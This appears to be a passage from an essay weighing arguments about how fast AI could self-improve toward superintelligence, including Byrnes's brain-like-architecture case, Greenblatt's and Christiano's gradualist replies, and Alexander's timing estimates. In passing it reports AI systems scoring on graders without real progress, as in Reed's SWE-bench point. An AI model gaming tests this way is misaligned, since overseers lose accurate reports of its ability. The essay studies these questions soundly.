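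Suppose the program improves over a million steps while a second network watches and learns to predict its moves. Developers then freeze the second network's weights, as they do with a released language model. Byrnes asks whether this imitator could keep getting better at the game as the original did. The original improved by repeatedly changing its weights. With its weights frozen, the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An ideal learner that searched through every possible computer program could find the original's learning algorithm and run it. A real network can come only as close as its fixed structure allows, and Byrnes thinks this isn't close enough to be useful.

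In the comments, Byrnes applies the point to language models with a thought experiment. Someone trains a model on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then gives the finished model linear algebra textbooks to read without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books. To write each word or piece of a word, the model passes the text through a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices and matrix multiplication, and he believes the whole chain of concepts is too long for a single pass. The next pass uses the same weights, so the textbook would be as unintelligible as before. A human student who spends months with the book comes to understand it because her brain changes.

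Nobody has run this experiment, and one commenter on the post wasn't convinced. The commenter argued that a reasoning model isn't restricted to one pass, because it can use the text it generates as further input. It could write an explanation of a new concept in terms that its early layers quickly recognize, and reinforcement learning could reward explanations that work. Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains explanations like that. The commenter partly agreed but added that automating AI research may not require learning anything as deep as linear algebra from scratch. Statistics, programming and machine learning are already mature subjects, and the models have been trained on text about all of them.

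A model could be incapable of founding a new science and still find thousands of improvements to how laboratories train models. This is the strongest objection to the view that language models limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Others hope that better notes will make up for fixed weights. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that newer models use their memory files more sensibly, where earlier ones brought up notes in unrelated conversations, and predicts that these files will become quite useful. Byrnes replies with the case of someone from 30,000 BC who receives a database of facts about lasers. This person would need years of study before the database could help them design a better laser scanner, because every entry would use words they didn't understand.

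Developers do change a model's weights every time they train it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers already goes beyond imitation, and suspects that cost keeps developers from offering continual learning. Another quotes Byrnes as saying that his argument doesn't settle whether developers could turn this later training into real continual learning, although he believes they can't.

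The speed of improvement depends heavily on retraining. When a model runs experiments and the results go into its successor's training, the laboratory and its models together learn continually, even though each released model has fixed weights. Fixed weights lengthen the time between models but don't stop this learning.

Mathematics is the closest there has been to a test of whether models can go beyond what people know. Byrnes wrote in March 2026 that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models hadn't produced useful new conceptual frames, despite their achievements. In October, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

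If most of these results hold up, it is no longer plausible that training on human text confines a model to what humans have already worked out. Byrnes's narrower claim could still be true, since a model can prove a new theorem by combining old ideas in a way nobody had tried. Counting manuscripts doesn't show whether any contains a concept that mathematicians will go on to use. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so success there may not carry over to research where results are harder to judge.

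But the narrower claim is hard to test. One commenter told Byrnes that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert programming in unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read two billion lines of code could do such work without learning anything new. He may be right, but the same reasoning could be used after any success to say that it hadn't required real learning. The linear algebra experiment would be a fairer test because it specifies in advance what the model hasn't been taught.

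### Racing ahead at some things only

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for the narrow acceleration mentioned earlier, in which models improve ever faster at the tasks that improve AI but at little else. As A rises, further gains in A may become harder to turn into broad capability, or skill at the work that the wider economy needs. Suppose that E = 1.2, so that A is accelerating, and that each 1 per cent rise in A reduces the effect of A on broad capability by 0.3 per cent. Broad capability would accelerate only if 1.2 − 0.3 exceeded 1, and it is 0.9. By the time A has risen a thousandfold, its yearly percentage growth has quadrupled, while that of broad capability has halved.

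Cunningham and colleagues think this could happen if ordinary scaling is enough to make AI better than people at optimising algorithms, which computers already do well, while a lack of data holds back other practical skills.

Even the narrow acceleration could stall. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and that AI can improve only one of them. If the computing costs of the two processes add up, overall efficiency A depends on the efficiencies of the parts, A1 and A2, like this:

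1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Let A1 and A2 both start at 1. Then 1/A is 2, and A is 0.5. Now AI improves A2 and leaves A1 alone:

| A2 | A | Overall gain since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | none |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 times |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.82 times |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.98 times |
| unlimited | 1.00 | 2 times |

However good the second process becomes, the first still costs as much as ever, so A can only double. At the start, a 1 per cent improvement in A2 raises A by 0.5 per cent. When A2 reaches 100, the same improvement raises A by about 0.01 per cent. (The arithmetic is the same as in the σ = 0.5 case above, where unlimited researchers could only double research effort.)

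Someone who measured only the early part of such a growth spurt might mistake it for the start of an explosion. With enough different processes, one spurt could follow another, and the average speed would then depend on how long AI took to start working on each new bottleneck.

Spurts could also be short because AI uses up the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues say many people have noticed that gains may soon tail off when AI systems optimise an algorithm on their own. They also suspect that AI systems doing research could be good at raising benchmark scores but less good at making major breakthroughs, such as finding a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. In that case, self-improvement would speed up the kind of progress that does least to overcome its own limits.

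### Problems that only the outside world supplies

Reed goes further. He accepts that AI research may soon be fully automatic but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. In his view, nobody gets good at solving problems without practising on them, and most of the important problems come only from slow, expensive contact with the world. He credits versions of this view to Herbie Bradley and to Patel, who has written that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed". In a passage Reed quotes, Patel also suspects that AI companies build valuable skills into their models because they expect the models to keep generalising poorly.

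Reed argues that for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist, so the usual answer, that better algorithms will learn from much less data, doesn't help. Programming is the exception, because programmers left their actual work on the internet. For negotiating a deal or winning an election, the internet mainly has descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like training a chess program on commentary without showing it any games.

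Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. An AI inside a data centre would have to judge its progress by tests, which measure real progress imperfectly. By his account, human maintainers would reject almost half of the software repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a well-known programming test. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and he expects an isolated AI to improve at its tests without improving as much at anything else. He also borrows an argument about markets from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Some of what customers want forms only when they have a real product in front of them and decide whether to buy it, so even a very good simulator couldn't work it all out in advance.

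An AI with continual learning might not need all this practice beforehand. It could be deployed knowing little and learn quickly, as a capable person does in a new job. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such an AI, since they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning algorithm was best.

This is the least convincing step in his argument. A laboratory could leave an entire subject out of training and measure how quickly different systems learn it, which would put Byrnes's linear algebra experiment to practical use. Games and old scientific data could supply many more such tests. The tests wouldn't cover everything, but schooling doesn't either, and people still learn new jobs afterwards.

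Reed's case is stronger against a sudden jump to competence in every field. Some feedback takes a fixed amount of time no matter how clever the learner is. A drug trial lasts months, and a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Many copies of a model could work for different customers at once and pool what they learned. That would produce more experience per month, but it wouldn't make any single trial finish sooner.

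Reed says much less about the loop inside AI research. In a footnote, he counts coding as a clear exception because Anthropic is its own customer. Its engineers use the model every day and see the model's failures in their own work. The world's slowness could therefore keep AI from becoming good at everything at once, while the models kept getting better quite quickly at improving their successors.

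## The case that a brain-like architecture would improve far faster

A shortage of chips, data or practice tasks would do less to slow an AI that learned the way people do. People learn without data centres, read a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a language model, and can take up unfamiliar work without anyone first writing graded exercises for it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that someone will eventually build an AI that learns like this, and that it will go from seemingly irrelevant to superhuman in about two years at most. ("Foom" is an old nickname for a very sudden takeoff.)

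He reasons that the human cortex proves that a fairly simple, general learning algorithm exists, that language models don't have it, and that it needs very little computing power. He expects sudden progress because he thinks that once an AI with this algorithm does anything impressive, very little further research will be needed to reach *superintelligence*, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

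### The cortex as an existence proof

The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and Byrnes thinks it runs a single learning algorithm. People used that algorithm to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with life on the African savannah. Evolution can't have prepared the brain for each of these separately, because the genome is small and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Byrnes concludes that the brain contains a compact method for working things out, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

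Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do. If one of them were correct and complete, a programmer could turn it into software that sees, reasons and runs companies. Existing simulations fall far short of that, so Byrnes infers that nobody has found the algorithm yet.

An AI with a brain-like architecture would need no special preparation for each new job. A person can get much better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within a few hours, using the brain she already has. Byrnes expects that developers who want a language model to run a restaurant will collect files from successful restaurants or build a restaurant simulator, while human owners need neither. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that this difference matters much for the speed of progress, since a capable enough AI could do the preparation itself, quickly and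 cheaply. That may come true, but Reed's example, in which an engineer spends a week on a single practice task, is still far from it.

A commenter who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, disagreed that the cortex is the important part. They thought it does roughly what a language model does, which is to build a huge predictive model of the world. They expected the main difference between people and language models to come from the areas below the cortex. If so, developers could add the missing parts to a language model instead of starting again.

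The brain also seems to have more than one way of learning. When an animal learns to blink at a sound that comes with a puff of air, the learning depends on the cerebellum. If there is a gap between the sound and the puff, the animal also needs its hippocampus and part of its prefrontal cortex. Learned fear depends on the amygdala. These are very simple kinds of learning, though, so we can't infer much from them about which part of the brain does science.

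Byrnes replies that the parts outside the cortex are either irrelevant to language models or use methods that AI researchers already know, such as learning to predict rewards. He adds that even if this is wrong, the algorithm of the whole brain must still fit in the genome. This supports the claim that a compact algorithm exists, but it gives less reason to think that anyone will understand it quickly. One commenter estimated that the genetic code for the brain is about a megabyte and pointed out that people may still need a long time to decipher it.

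Byrnes gives no argument in the original post for the claim that language models lack this algorithm. He says only that he believes it and that everyone will find out fairly soon. His later argument about frozen weights and continual learning gives the claim some support, but it has the weaknesses already described.

### What Byrnes expects, in numbers

*Foom & Doom 1* puts figures on most of the argument. They are guesses, and Byrnes presents them as guesses.

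| Quantity | Byrnes's guess in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hardware for human-level AI at human speed, training included | about one consumer gaming graphics card |
| Training compute | a thousandth of what language models used in 2022 |
| Length of a training run, from random weights to adult human level | a couple of weeks |
| Research needed to get from "clearly relevant" to superintelligence | 0–30 person-years |
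| Time on the calendar for that step | 0–2 years |
| Arrival of the new architecture | probably in 5–25 years |

The 2022 figure is for GPT-4, which OpenAI released the following year. Training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, so Byrnes's guess comes to about 2 × 10²². A single gaming card might need many months for that, but he expects researchers to use something like ten data-centre chips, which is still very cheap. He assumes that the AI would learn more than 100 times as fast as a child, partly because many copies could gather experience in parallel, but fitting twenty years of growing up into two weeks would take a speed-up of about 500.

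Byrnes bases his hardware guess on his opinions about what the brain computes, and other people's estimates differ widely. If he is right, the shortage of experimental compute that Whitfill and Wu worry about would hardly apply, because a small group could afford one complete training run after another. He thinks tens of thousands of people or organisations could train a superintelligence from scratch.

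Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years. Byrnes says that language-model developers in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* spend millions of person-years on the same step, more than 30,000 times as much.

The step begins only when an architecture is clearly relevant, which for Byrnes means that it helps with AI research, opens up large new markets or is visibly intelligent, so that many people see it as a path to human-level AI. Until then it might resemble probabilistic programming today, a branch of AI that has some enthusiasts and has won on a few benchmarks, but that most people ignore. Language models make the threshold harder to reach, because a new architecture won't attract much attention or money until it can do things that language models can't.

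Byrnes's estimate covers only the final stage of developing brain-like AI, after the results begin to look impressive. Most of the work comes before that, and people have been doing it for decades and may need decades more. He has compared this earlier work to rocket research in a world that has only aeroplanes. A better heat shield for a rocket does nothing for an aeroplane, so people who judge research by whether it improves aeroplanes will overlook it.

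### The comparison with AlphaZero

Byrnes expects such a short last stretch because a brain-like AI wouldn't get its abilities by imitation. Imitation quickly gives language models something like human knowledge, but developers then have to find another way to take them further. AlphaZero, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned chess and Go without any human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. Getting a program like this to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but the same method then takes it well past the best humans with very little extra work.

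He expects the same of brain-like AI. He thinks any flaw in its learning algorithm serious enough to stop it at human level would have stopped it earlier, before it could use language or do intellectual work that language models can't. He cites Nicaraguan Sign Language as evidence that people don't learn mainly by imitation, because children created it when they had no grammatical language to copy.

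Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, looked at how quickly such a program moved through the range of human skill. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, was about as good as the thousandth-best human Go player after 15 hours of training and somewhat better than the best human after 40. Passing the top thousand players therefore took longer than catching up with them from nothing. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human to far beyond the best human would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, if the developers chose a suitable design for each level.

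This doesn't refute Byrnes, because his claim is about how much research is needed, not how much computation, and nobody had to invent anything between the fifteenth hour and the fortieth. But it makes the comparison depend on his guess about hardware. If human-level AI takes ten chips for two weeks, 300 times as much computation takes 3,000 chips for two weeks, which a large AI company could easily spare. If the first human-level system fills one of the world's largest data centres, nobody will have one 300 times as large, and the developers will have to wait for better algorithms or more chips.

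Go is also unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. The program can easily play millions of games and use the rules to determine exactly who won. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that in most fields failed experiments use up resources and useful data is scarce, so a program that learned this way would advance more slowly.

Byrnes answers that a superintelligence wouldn't have to know everything when its training ended. He imagines a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann who have never heard of cryptocurrency. They spend a day on it, which for them is months or years of reading and trying out code, and then understand it better than any human expert. That is plausible for cryptocurrency, because everything they need is already on a computer. Reed's point about slow feedback would still apply to anything such an AI could learn only from the outside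 world.

### A sharp takeoff without self-improvement

In Bostrom's terms, people who hold the self-acceleration view expect effort to outpace a rising difficulty, while Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low for a brain-like AI, at least between its first impressive results and superintelligence. An ordinary amount of human effort would then be enough for a sharp takeoff, even if the feedback loop were far too weak to sustain an acceleration.

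He lists several ways to improve on a human-level AI that need no new theory and that people can't apply to their own brains. Developers could give it more artificial neurons, run it faster, or make it more interested in ideas than in gossip and status. They could also copy it and let the copies share what they have learned directly between their weights.

Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky here. In Byrnes's reading, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* gives great weight to the moment when AI becomes good at AI research. Yudkowsky thought that human brains were very inefficient and human institutions even more so, and that an AI would therefore do the research far better than people and improve itself rapidly. Byrnes accepts that this could happen, but he thinks it comes too late to matter much. An AI that good at research would owe its skill to a general ability to work things out,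 so it would be just as formidable in every other field. Self-improvement would only cut a little off the end of an already short period. Byrnes imagines Yudkowsky objecting that the million von Neumanns could improve their own algorithms further, and he agrees, but asks whether it would make any difference by then.

Language models are some evidence against Byrnes's order of events. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code while it still couldn't found and run a company, so an AI can acquire a large share of the skills used in AI research before it is generally competent. Byrnes would probably say that this happened only because language models learn by imitation and the internet is full of code to copy, and that a brain-like AI would have no such shortcut. Still, the example shows that his order doesn't hold for all AI.

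If Byrnes is right, ordinary economic signs would give little warning of superintelligence. Engineers would do better to work on the next version than to turn the current one into a product, and cheap training would reduce the need for revenue. Byrnes mainly expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has widely deployed the new architecture. He wouldn't rule out a single training run going from irrelevant to superhuman within a week. A group with a long lead could choose to go slowly if it also kept the algorithm secret, but he thinks this would add months at best.

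### What might slow it down

One objection, of a kind Byrnes associates with Christiano, is that developers could use size, speed and copying before AI reaches human level, to make up for the faults of an early version. That version would then be useful sooner and improve gradually. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs an ingredient that is slow to obtain. If one ingredient is easy, another must be holding progress back, so they can't all be easy. The slow ingredient would have to let the AI do impressive things but keep it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Byrnes can't think of such an ingredient and challenges his critics to name one.

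One commenter suggested that a brain-like architecture might depend on a series of innovations, say twenty, each hard to discover. Evolution works in small steps and keeps what helps, so each innovation was probably useful before the later ones appeared. An AI with only some of them might be extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could still take a long time.

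Another commenter replied that people needn't discover the parts in the order evolution added them. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Rat brains may also already use all the important ideas, in which case researchers would only have to build a larger version.

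Byrnes replied that the early innovations would leave an AI worse than a language model, so they would come before anyone was impressed. That is reasonable for the first few, but it leaves open whether the AI would overtake language models after ten of the twenty innovations or after eighteen.

Even if this estimate of the remaining research is far too low, the work might not take much longer. If 900 person-years remained instead of 30, a company that had just seen impressive results could put 900 people on the problem and perhaps finish in a year. But those people would have to work in parallel, and Trammell's argument about the limits on parallel research gives some reason to doubt that they could. Extra people would help much less if each idea depended on the one before.

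A simple algorithm can also need years of tuning. Greenblatt says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developing it took many years of research. He suggests that the slow part is making a new algorithm efficient, which is central to the case that progress would stay gradual. Byrnes expects researchers to have done much of this work while the architecture still looks irrelevant, because few people would wait through a year-long training run if a few months of programming could make it much shorter. He also expects them to get help from about 100,000 neuroscience papers, whose details would become useful once somebody understood in outline how the brain works.

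### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would probably have built it by now, given the rewards. Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear many years after they could have, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These are weak examples, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on designing better suitcases. A better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, which has carried a million-dollar prize for years and could still turn out to have a short proof. Byrnes relies more on the brain, which shows that there is something left to find whether or not the search has been thorough.

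But the brain's example can't be used to predict when a brain-like architecture will arrive. Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years allows for surprises in both directions. Language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and a cheap architecture wouldn't have to wait for huge data centres or a newly trained workforce. One commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a breakthrough within ten years if language models stalled, since neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Another answered that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary experiments. The second commenter roughly estimated that matching a human brain's lifetime computation cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. Even so, the same commenter put the chance of human-level AI within a decade at only about 20 per cent if progress with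 language models stalled.

### What Byrnes changed in 2026

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he no longer liked to say that language models would "plateau", because they might keep getting better at many things, as chess programs do, without ever matching people at others. He admitted that their progress on longer tasks would have surprised him if he had been made to predict it. But he still expected a brain-like AI to go from obscurity to radical superintelligence in a year or two, or less, and still thought that recursive self-improvement had little to do with it.

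His *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that people have overstated the algorithmic improvements behind language models' progress. He cited it in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July, since brain-like AI would take off more slowly if it needed a similarly long series of improvements. He thinks the real improvements depend on features of language models that a brain-like AI wouldn't share. It wouldn't rely on training data for its abilities, so better data would matter little, and its low computing needs would let researchers test ideas much faster.

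Byrnes says he is not an expert on training language models and that their history is not very strong evidence about a different architecture. His original argument already assumes the two differences he names. Someone who thinks the first brain-like systems will learn from human data and fill a data centre has no reason to expect them to improve any faster.

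## The case that a new architecture would continue the trend

The first brain-like systems might well fill a data centre, because new technologies usually start out poor and expensive. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, bases the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff on this pattern. The argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody will build a fairly powerful AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. If the weaker AI is nearly as useful, people will already rely on it, and AI will have changed the world a great deal by the time the stronger one arrives. This argument doesn't depend on how language models work, so it should also apply to whatever replaces them.

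### How fast a "slow" takeoff can be

To avoid the usual vagueness about what counts as a takeoff, the research group AI Impacts quotes Christiano's test, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Christiano also expects output to double over eight years before it doubles in two.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example of how rapid a change can pass the test. Suppose AI output simply adds to human output and triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output equals human output at the start of that year, because the total goes from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 as large. The total would therefore have almost doubled over those four years even if human output were constant, and ordinary growth in human output takes it past double. This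 takeoff counts as slow, although AI went from about 1 per cent of the economy to 75 per cent in five years.

If AI output grew tenfold a year, the takeoff would fail the test. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced an eighth as much as people, and it would take total output from 1.125 to 2.25 times what people produced at the start of that year. Over the previous four years, world output would have grown by only about a quarter, even with human output growing by 3 per cent a year.

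People who hold the continuity view can expect very rapid progress. Christiano has suggested that once AI doubles the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. His view rules out a jump from AI that hardly matters to AI that overwhelms everything else.

### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky parted

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this in a long online exchange. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the outcome Yudkowsky expected as a "phase change", like water turning to steam. Christiano replied that years before any AI could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one would be able to do so in a month, so the earlier system would be the one that took off.

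Yudkowsky thought the decisive system might be the first to have a "real core of generality", or the first to cross a threshold beyond which its improvements would sustain further improvement. He compared this threshold to the one in a nuclear pile, where each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. If 1,000 splittings cause 999 more on average, the reaction dies away, but if they cause 1,001, it keeps growing. As Christiano would predict, a slightly worse pile came shortly before the first one to cross the threshold, but it had so little output that it was useless as a source of power.

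The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. A reaction that grows by 0.1% each round needs about 700 rounds to double. A nuclear pile completes many rounds a second, but a laboratory that trained one model every six months would take about 350 years to double its models' ability at that rate. Crossing a threshold leads to a sudden takeoff only if the rounds are short or each one brings a large gain.

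Yudkowsky's other main example was the human brain. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the same "brain tech" but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make even their early systems useful. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change in design can bring a wide range of new skills at once. Such changes are possible, but engineers may build something useful by other means before they find one, as they already have with language models.

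Christiano called the core of generality "the real disagreement", and complained that it led to few differing predictions in advance. He and Yudkowsky did disagree about how inventions happen. Yudkowsky said that important prototypes often appear in parts of a large field where few people are looking. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team with as many people and as much computing power was building anything like it. Christiano thought AlphaGo could leap ahead because computer Go had mostly been the work of individual programmers until a large laboratory took it up. He expected AI to have no such neglected areas by the time it became very powerful, because the industry would have invested trillions of dollars.

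That is a good reply if the money goes to every promising approach, but most of it now goes to language models. A different architecture could remain as neglected as computer Go once was, which makes Christiano's argument weaker for a new architecture than for the next language model. He did consider a new technology that improves faster than the established one. It could produce a big leap if people ignored it until it was far ahead, but he bet that they would start using it while it was still slightly worse.

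The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the most relevant precedent. Yudkowsky asked whether graphs of AI performance jump when transformers were introduced. Christiano said they didn't jump much, and that transformers helped significantly but were not a huge leap compared with making models bigger. He admitted he had only one good graph in mind.

He also predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve slightly, and then speed up programming very significantly before anything more dramatic happened. That describes the years since 2021 quite well. But all those assistants were language models, so their history provides little evidence about what happens when one architecture replaces another.

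### Greenblatt's answer to Byrnes

Byrnes's idea of a simple core of intelligence is close to Yudkowsky's. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt answered Byrnes much as Christiano might have. Greenblatt's argument doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence. He expects a takeoff of roughly six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade.

Greenblatt argues that before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will have an early version of the same algorithm that wastes most of its computing power. This version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating them at some tasks. A large company could still run it. Greenblatt expects such a system to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card is enough to train a superintelligence. Closing the thousandfold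 gap would take a little over six years if efficiency tripled every year, or three years if it grew tenfold every year.

Greenblatt also expects developers to combine the new algorithm with imitation or with existing language models. Engineers can use imitation even though the brain may not learn mainly by copying. He thinks people would probably perform better if they could absorb as many good examples as a language model does. Combined with imitation or a language model, a half-finished brain-like algorithm might be valuable long before it could work on its own.

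Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which a clever woman, Alice, has a module in her brain that makes her automatically repeat whatever she has heard Bob say in the same situation. Byrnes thinks this would hinder her learning, because she would repeat remarks that she would otherwise have questioned. It would help her to predict what Bob would say, but she could do that without copying him. He concludes that a system that relies partly on imitation will probably be no better than a language model, and perhaps worse. His claim about a sudden takeoff would then be unaffected, because it covers only the period after an AI starts doing impressive things that language models can't.

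The module poorly represents what developers would try. Greenblatt pointed out that training on miscellaneous computer code makes language models better at many other things, so they do more than repeat what they have seen. He said that people learn from examples too, and that human data would make progress through the human range smoother, whether one calls this imitation or prediction. The argument depends on whether developers can find some use for the data, even if the brain's own algorithm has no use for it.

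Byrnes also compared language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new architecture to AlphaGo and its successors, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt noticed that the analogy supports a different story from the one in *Foom & Doom 1*. It implies that language models will first become able to do a large share of human work, and that the new architecture will then overtake the best people over a year or two, using enormous computing power. The original AlphaGo also started by imitating human games, and it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, overtook it the next year. The system that combined imitation with other training was therefore formidable before the pure one arrived, as Greenblatt would expect, but it was overtaken within the two years that Byrnes allows.

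Their timetables also overlap, since Byrnes allows up to two years and Greenblatt's range starts at six months. They differ more about what would happen beforehand. In Greenblatt's version, large companies would already be running early forms of the new AI at great expense, and other people would have a chance to notice. Byrnes thinks a small group could reach that point with almost nobody paying attention.

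Smooth progress in ability can still have sudden effects. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* expected a new architecture's memory and continual learning to start out bad and improve gradually, but its usefulness to jump. Suppose a person does a job for $100, and checking an AI's version of it costs $20. As the AI improves, the cost falls towards $20 but can't go lower while someone has to check the work. Once the AI is reliable enough to need no checking, the cost drops almost to nothing, even if the last improvement in reliability was small.

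### How long until the next architecture

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in May 2026 that people who think AI needs a new architecture shouldn't find that need reassuring. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. Google researchers introduced the transformer nine years ago, so by this rule the next advance of similar importance would probably come in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to about 2010, so an advance as important as that would probably come in about sixteen.

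The usual justification is that, without other information, we could be anywhere in the interval between the last big advance and the next. There is then a 25 per cent chance that we are in its final quarter. If so, the nine years since the transformer make up at least three-quarters of the interval, the whole interval is at most twelve years, and the next advance is at most three years away. In general, the chance of a comparable advance within t years is

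t / (T + t)

which reaches 25 per cent when t is T/3. For deep learning that is a little over five years.

The table applies the formula to these two milestones and to two others on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, or models that reason in writing before they answer (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
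| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander concludes that even sceptics should see a 25 per cent chance of the necessary advance within three to five years. But the same rule gives a 25 per cent chance that an advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years.

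The answer depends mostly on which row one chooses. Alexander thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning, because it seems a reasonable way to imitate how the brain learns. That leaves the middle rows. LeCun accepts deep learning but rejects language models, so his position fits the transformer row, and Marcus's fits the row below it. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that nobody has yet found the cortex's algorithm could reasonably choose the 1967 row, and would then have to wait twenty years for the same 25 per cent chance.

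Alexander also chose the milestones with hindsight. Few people in 2017 could have known how important the transformer would become, and ChatGPT didn't appear until five years later. If somebody published the next great architecture in 2023, it wouldn't be on the list yet, and the wait might already be over. But the next advance as big as the transformer may not be the one AI needs, and AI may need more than one.

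The rule works for people who ask at a random moment, since a quarter of every interval is its final quarter, but 2026 isn't a random moment. Alexander thinks the next advance will come sooner than the rule predicts because, he says, AI has far more researchers than it used to, and he expects AI itself to join them. He also says that leading laboratories won't risk pursuing other architectures while language models keep improving with scale. If he is right, the growth in researchers has helped the search for a successor less than it seems, but nine years without one are also weaker evidence that one is hard to find.

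### Starting where language models stop

The early arrival of a new architecture wouldn't show that progress would continue at the old speed. Alexander argues from history that it would. He says new architectures have let scaling continue after an older one stopped turning extra computing power into results efficiently. If language models hit a wall, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try the alternatives they already have. Progress would then resume "wherever LLMs stop working, going at the same rate".

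There is fairly good reason to expect the trend to resume at the same level, because a company has little use for a new architecture that is much worse than its language models and will want to switch as soon as the new one is somewhat better. But the company's choice doesn't determine how fast the new architecture improves afterwards. If it gains twice as much from each addition of computing power, it could pass language models without any visible jump and then steadily widen its lead. Byrnes mentions a 2020 paper on scaling laws in which transformers and an older design, the LSTM, followed different curves, so architectures don't always improve at the same rate.

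One of Alexander's own points makes a jump more likely. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that a new architecture wouldn't have to wait because the computing power already exists. At the fourfold to fivefold yearly growth mentioned earlier, training compute increases about 1,000 to 3,000 times in five years. Transformers improved gradually as computing power grew, but a new architecture could go from a small experiment to a full data centre in one or two training runs and make similar gains in months. This would shorten the delay after a wall, but it would also make the subsequent progress more like what Byrnes predicts.

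### Language models as inventors of their replacement

If language models find the next architecture themselves, their progress may determine when it arrives. A commenter on one of Byrnes's earlier posts suggested that more computing power might produce a system that is clunky and unsuitable for many purposes but just good enough to develop a better architecture within a year or two. The commenter didn't claim to know that this would happen, but said that no argument so far had ruled it out.

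Byrnes has two replies. First, he compares language models to research tools like Google. He made that comparison in June 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, though a system can write a lot of code without having a good idea for a new architecture. Second, he isn't sure he would care even if language models found the new architecture almost unaided, because he is concerned with what happens after the change.

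He is right to separate how fast the new architecture improves from who discovered it. Its rate of improvement will depend on how good the first version is and how hard the remaining problems are, and neither follows from who discovered it. Byrnes's compact algorithm would need just as little further research if a language model found it as if a neuroscientist did.

However, language models could still help with whatever research remained. Suppose the first version needs the thousandfold improvement in Greenblatt's example, which would take a little over six years if efficiency tripled every year. If language models made that research ten times as fast, it would take about seven and a half months. Greenblatt allows for something like this, since he thinks a sudden leap is especially unlikely before AI can automate AI research. But language models that could speed up research tenfold would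 probably have been speeding up their own improvement before the switch to the new architecture, so even a takeoff of a few months might not look like a break in the trend.

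## Where past efficiency gains came from

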